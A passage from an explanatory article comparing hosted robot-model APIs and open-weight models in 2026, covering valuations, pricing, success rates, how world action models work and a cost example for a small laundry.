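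Dream Labs openly plans to use recordings from useful robots to improve the model for the next robot, and it expects every robot in a home to become "a source of new training data". Customers therefore have good reason to read its terms before connecting a camera. Li describes how Dexmal's customers can use records of failures to improve their own models, but doesn't mention whether Dexmal may use those records too.

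### Investors and revenue

On 27 October 2026, two weeks after the beta opened, Bloomberg reported that Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. According to Dina's account of the report, the company had no revenue yet, and the beta had increased investors' interest. Two earlier investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were discussing leading the round. The deal wasn't final at the time, and there doesn't appear to be any later news that it closed.

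Physical Intelligence's valuation had already risen from $2.4 billion in November 2024 to $5.6 billion a year later and $11.5 billion earlier in 2026. Generalist's valuation was much lower, at $2 billion in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Jeff Bezos has invested in both companies.

Generalist has customers but hasn't named them. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Bloomberg that GEN-1 was starting to become commercially viable "for very simple tasks" (Quartz, 2026). These typically take less than a minute and don't vary much. A waitlist could help the company find more businesses with tasks like that.

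Skild AI, which also makes software for robots, is further ahead in sales. It was valued at $14 billion in January, and in September it said its annual run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million. That makes the valuation about 140 times the run rate, although the valuation is eight months older than the revenue figure.

To match that ratio at a $20 billion valuation, Physical Intelligence would need about $143 million in annual revenue. The Pi API's early users were fourteen companies and the participants in a hackathon. The company hasn't announced a price, but at Dream Labs' $3 an hour it would have to sell about 48 million hours a year, enough for nearly 24,000 robots working 2,000 hours each.

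Income from the API is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for opening it in October. Evidence that other companies want the models may be worth more for now. If the beta raised a $20 billion valuation by 1%, the company would be worth $200 million more on paper. However, Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the talks, and some of them may want the round to succeed. An increase in investor interest also doesn't prove that the company launched the beta to attract it.

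### Dream-1, from $3 an hour

Dream Labs announced its public API on 19 October, along with $90 million in seed funding. Its founders had worked on Nvidia's GR00T robot models. The company calls the service the first publicly available API for a robot foundation model (Koetsier, 2026, *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?*). Whether it was first depends on the definition, because Dexmal had launched a hosted service for developers in July.

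Dream-1 is a *world action model*, which predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move. If the towel robot used one, the model would generate a short video of the corner lifting and folding over, and the matching gripper movements. An ordinary VLA outputs only the movements. π0.7 can use generated pictures too, but it gets them from a separate image model.

Predicting video lets the model learn from recordings that contain no robot commands. A video of a person folding a towel shows how cloth hangs and creases, even though it doesn't specify any joint angles. Koetsier reports that Dream-1 learned from videos of people doing everyday tasks. The video company Runway reports a similar benefit in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026). After fine-tuning, its models that had learned from web video placed objects about as accurately as those that had learned from video of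 teleoperated robots. The average error was about 16 centimeters for both groups, which would be too much for most jobs.

The model can predict the video and the movements together, or predict the video first and then the movements that would produce it. *OpenWAM*, an open framework from Stanford, supports both. Its video-first version succeeded on 68.4% of a set of long simulated tasks, and on 97.8% after its developers added training on robot video and adapted the model to predict frames in order.

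Dream-1 also deals with the lack of a common format for robots in its own way. *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕倩, 2026) explains that the model outputs where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, much as RT-2 did for one arm. The robot's own software then works out the joint angles. This lets one model control arms of different lengths. Dream Labs has used it on the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago, without any training data from that robot.

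Dream-1 doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it might choose a good gripper position that the arm can't reach, or can reach only by hitting a shelf with its elbow. 吕倩 notes that the model can therefore fail when there are obstacles or when the arm's joints don't bend far enough. It is designed for two-armed robots with parallel grippers (two fingers that close toward each other) and doesn't cover walking or human-like hands.

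Dream-1 is easy to try, since Dream Labs' sample program selects the model, sends it an observation and asks for an action in a few lines of code. Getting the model to do useful work is harder. Koetsier gives a success rate of 80% for simple pick-and-place tasks, and 吕倩 reports that Dream-1 averaged 59% in the company's own evaluation. The 59% is an average of task scores, which may include credit for unfinished work. An attempt cost nearly one-sixteenth as much as with Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon.

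The robots in the launch videos are also slow. Dream Labs sped up the clips from its testers' sites to eight times normal speed, so ten seconds of video represents 80 seconds of work. At $3 an hour, an 80-second attempt costs about 7 cents, or 8 cents per success if one attempt in five fails. A person earning $20 an hour who takes three seconds to move the same object costs less than 2 cents. Koetsier's headline gives a price of 75 cents an hour without explanation. Dream Labs and 吕倩 both give $3 as the starting price.

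If Dream-1 isn't good enough, a customer can send in demonstrations and pay for a custom model, which Koetsier reports takes hours to make. Li notes that in Dream Labs' simulated tests, fine-tuning made most robots better at following instructions, but not all, so even a customer with a supported robot would need to test the custom model against the original.

Dream Labs expects its first big market to be consumers and small teams, who don't need a robot to beat a person on cost or speed. It points out that a pair of robot arms can now cost $2,000, and that a $399 robot called Microduck sold more than 10,000 units in four days. Cheap arms increase the number of possible customers, but Microduck is less relevant because it is a walking, roller-skating duck, a kind of robot Dream-1 can't control.

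### Dexmal's training service

Dexmal's service focuses more on what to do after the first attempt fails. Dexmal launched it on 9 July 2026 and expanded it on 3 November. According to Li, developers can call its general model, DM0.5, or upload recordings and have the company train and host a version for their own robot. Li doesn't mention a waitlist or a price.

Suppose a customer wants a robot to put parcels onto a conveyor belt. Dexmal provides a guide to recording the first demonstrations, then fine-tunes DM0.5 on them. If the robot often grips parcels badly, an operator can take over when it does and record how to recover. Adding these corrections to the training data is called DAgger. For mistakes that persist, the service offers RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used for π\*0.6.

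The Pi API announcement describes a similar loop but mentions only fine-tuning. The API's customers have to decide for themselves which recordings to add, and Dexmal's guide could keep a small company from recording many hours of data that doesn't help.

Dexmal reports that robots using its service handled more than 1,200 parcels an hour with an overall success rate above 99%. At exactly those rates, a robot would still get 12 parcels an hour wrong. The company also reports 100% success on some single-step tasks under particular conditions. Li, whose account is otherwise enthusiastic, warns that a different robot or workplace may need more training. A customer outside China should also measure the network delay before relying on the service.

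### Models to download

When a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters and run it. Physical Intelligence's release of π0 included ready-made versions for research robots, code for fine-tuning, and example programs for connecting a robot. π0.5 is available in the same way. The company expected most users to fine-tune the model on recordings from their own robots, and warned that the ready-made versions might not work on a robot with a different setup.

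Downloadable world action models have followed, but training them can take a lot of computing power. robocurve's *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2* is a version of the 14-billion-parameter model DreamZero for the two-armed YAM. Training it took 5,145 recordings and eight Nvidia B200 data center chips, even though the developers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model.

A team at Vizuara adapted DreamZero to the SO-101, a cheap single arm, using 715 recordings contributed by the public. *DreamZero-SO101* (2026) reports that the model's predicted joint angles were typically off by about 2 degrees on held-out recordings from its training data, but by 11.9 degrees on a new dataset. On an arm 30 centimeters long, an error of 2 degrees at the shoulder moves the gripper by about a centimeter, which might still let it grasp an object, but an error of 11.9 degrees moves it by about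 6 centimeters, which makes it miss. A small company would probably need recordings from its own workshop to avoid errors that large.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also lists RLDX-1, a model for human-like robot hands, at $0.10 an hour, though that price may not include the computer it runs on. In September, Runway said it planned to release Praxis-1's parameters "in the coming months" and was offering the model only to selected partners until then.

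### A small laundry with one robot

A laundry that wanted its two-armed robot to fold towels for 2,000 hours a year would pay $6,000 to run the model at Dream Labs' starting price, plus any fine-tuning. π0.5 has no hourly charge, but the laundry would need a computer with a good graphics card and someone who can train the model and keep it working. If an engineer costs $75 an hour, $6,000 covers 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, and a first attempt at fine-tuning could easily take longer.

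| | Waitlisted API (Physical Intelligence, Generalist) | Open API (Dream Labs) | Open weights (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No price found | From $3 an hour; fine-tuning costs extra | A computer and an engineer's time |
| Skill needed | Recording and testing; no need to run training | Little to start; recording and testing for a custom model | Model training as well as recording and testing |
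| Control | The provider runs the model and can replace it | The provider runs the model | The laundry keeps the model and its recordings |
| Dependence on the provider | High, with no admission date | High | Low |

For most small companies, the choice between an open model and a hosted service is likely to depend on skill. Li suggests that perhaps only about a thousand people in China can effectively use the available tools for training open robot models. A laundry is unlikely to employ one of them, so it would probably do better with a hosted service if its internet connection is reliable.

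The laundry could start by trying Dream-1 for an eight-hour day, which would cost $24 at the starting price. If the robot manages some of the folds, the laundry can record demonstrations and pay for a custom model. If it manages none, the laundry has lost little and can record the same demonstrations to fine-tune π0.5, perhaps with a contractor's help. It makes sense to join both waitlists in the meantime, but not to promise a customer folded towels based on either.

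The laundry should keep its own copy of every recording, preferably in a common format such as LeRobot, which Dexmal's service accepts. The recordings may take weeks to make, and having them lets the laundry switch providers if a startup closes, raises its price or replaces a model that was working well. Ultra already uses more than one provider, packing orders with Physical Intelligence's models and testing Runway's Praxis-1.

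Some businesses have fewer options. Dream-1 wasn't designed for robots with one arm or a suction cup, so their owners would have to wait for one of the other APIs or fine-tune an open model. A factory that can't let camera images leave the building can't use a hosted service at any price.
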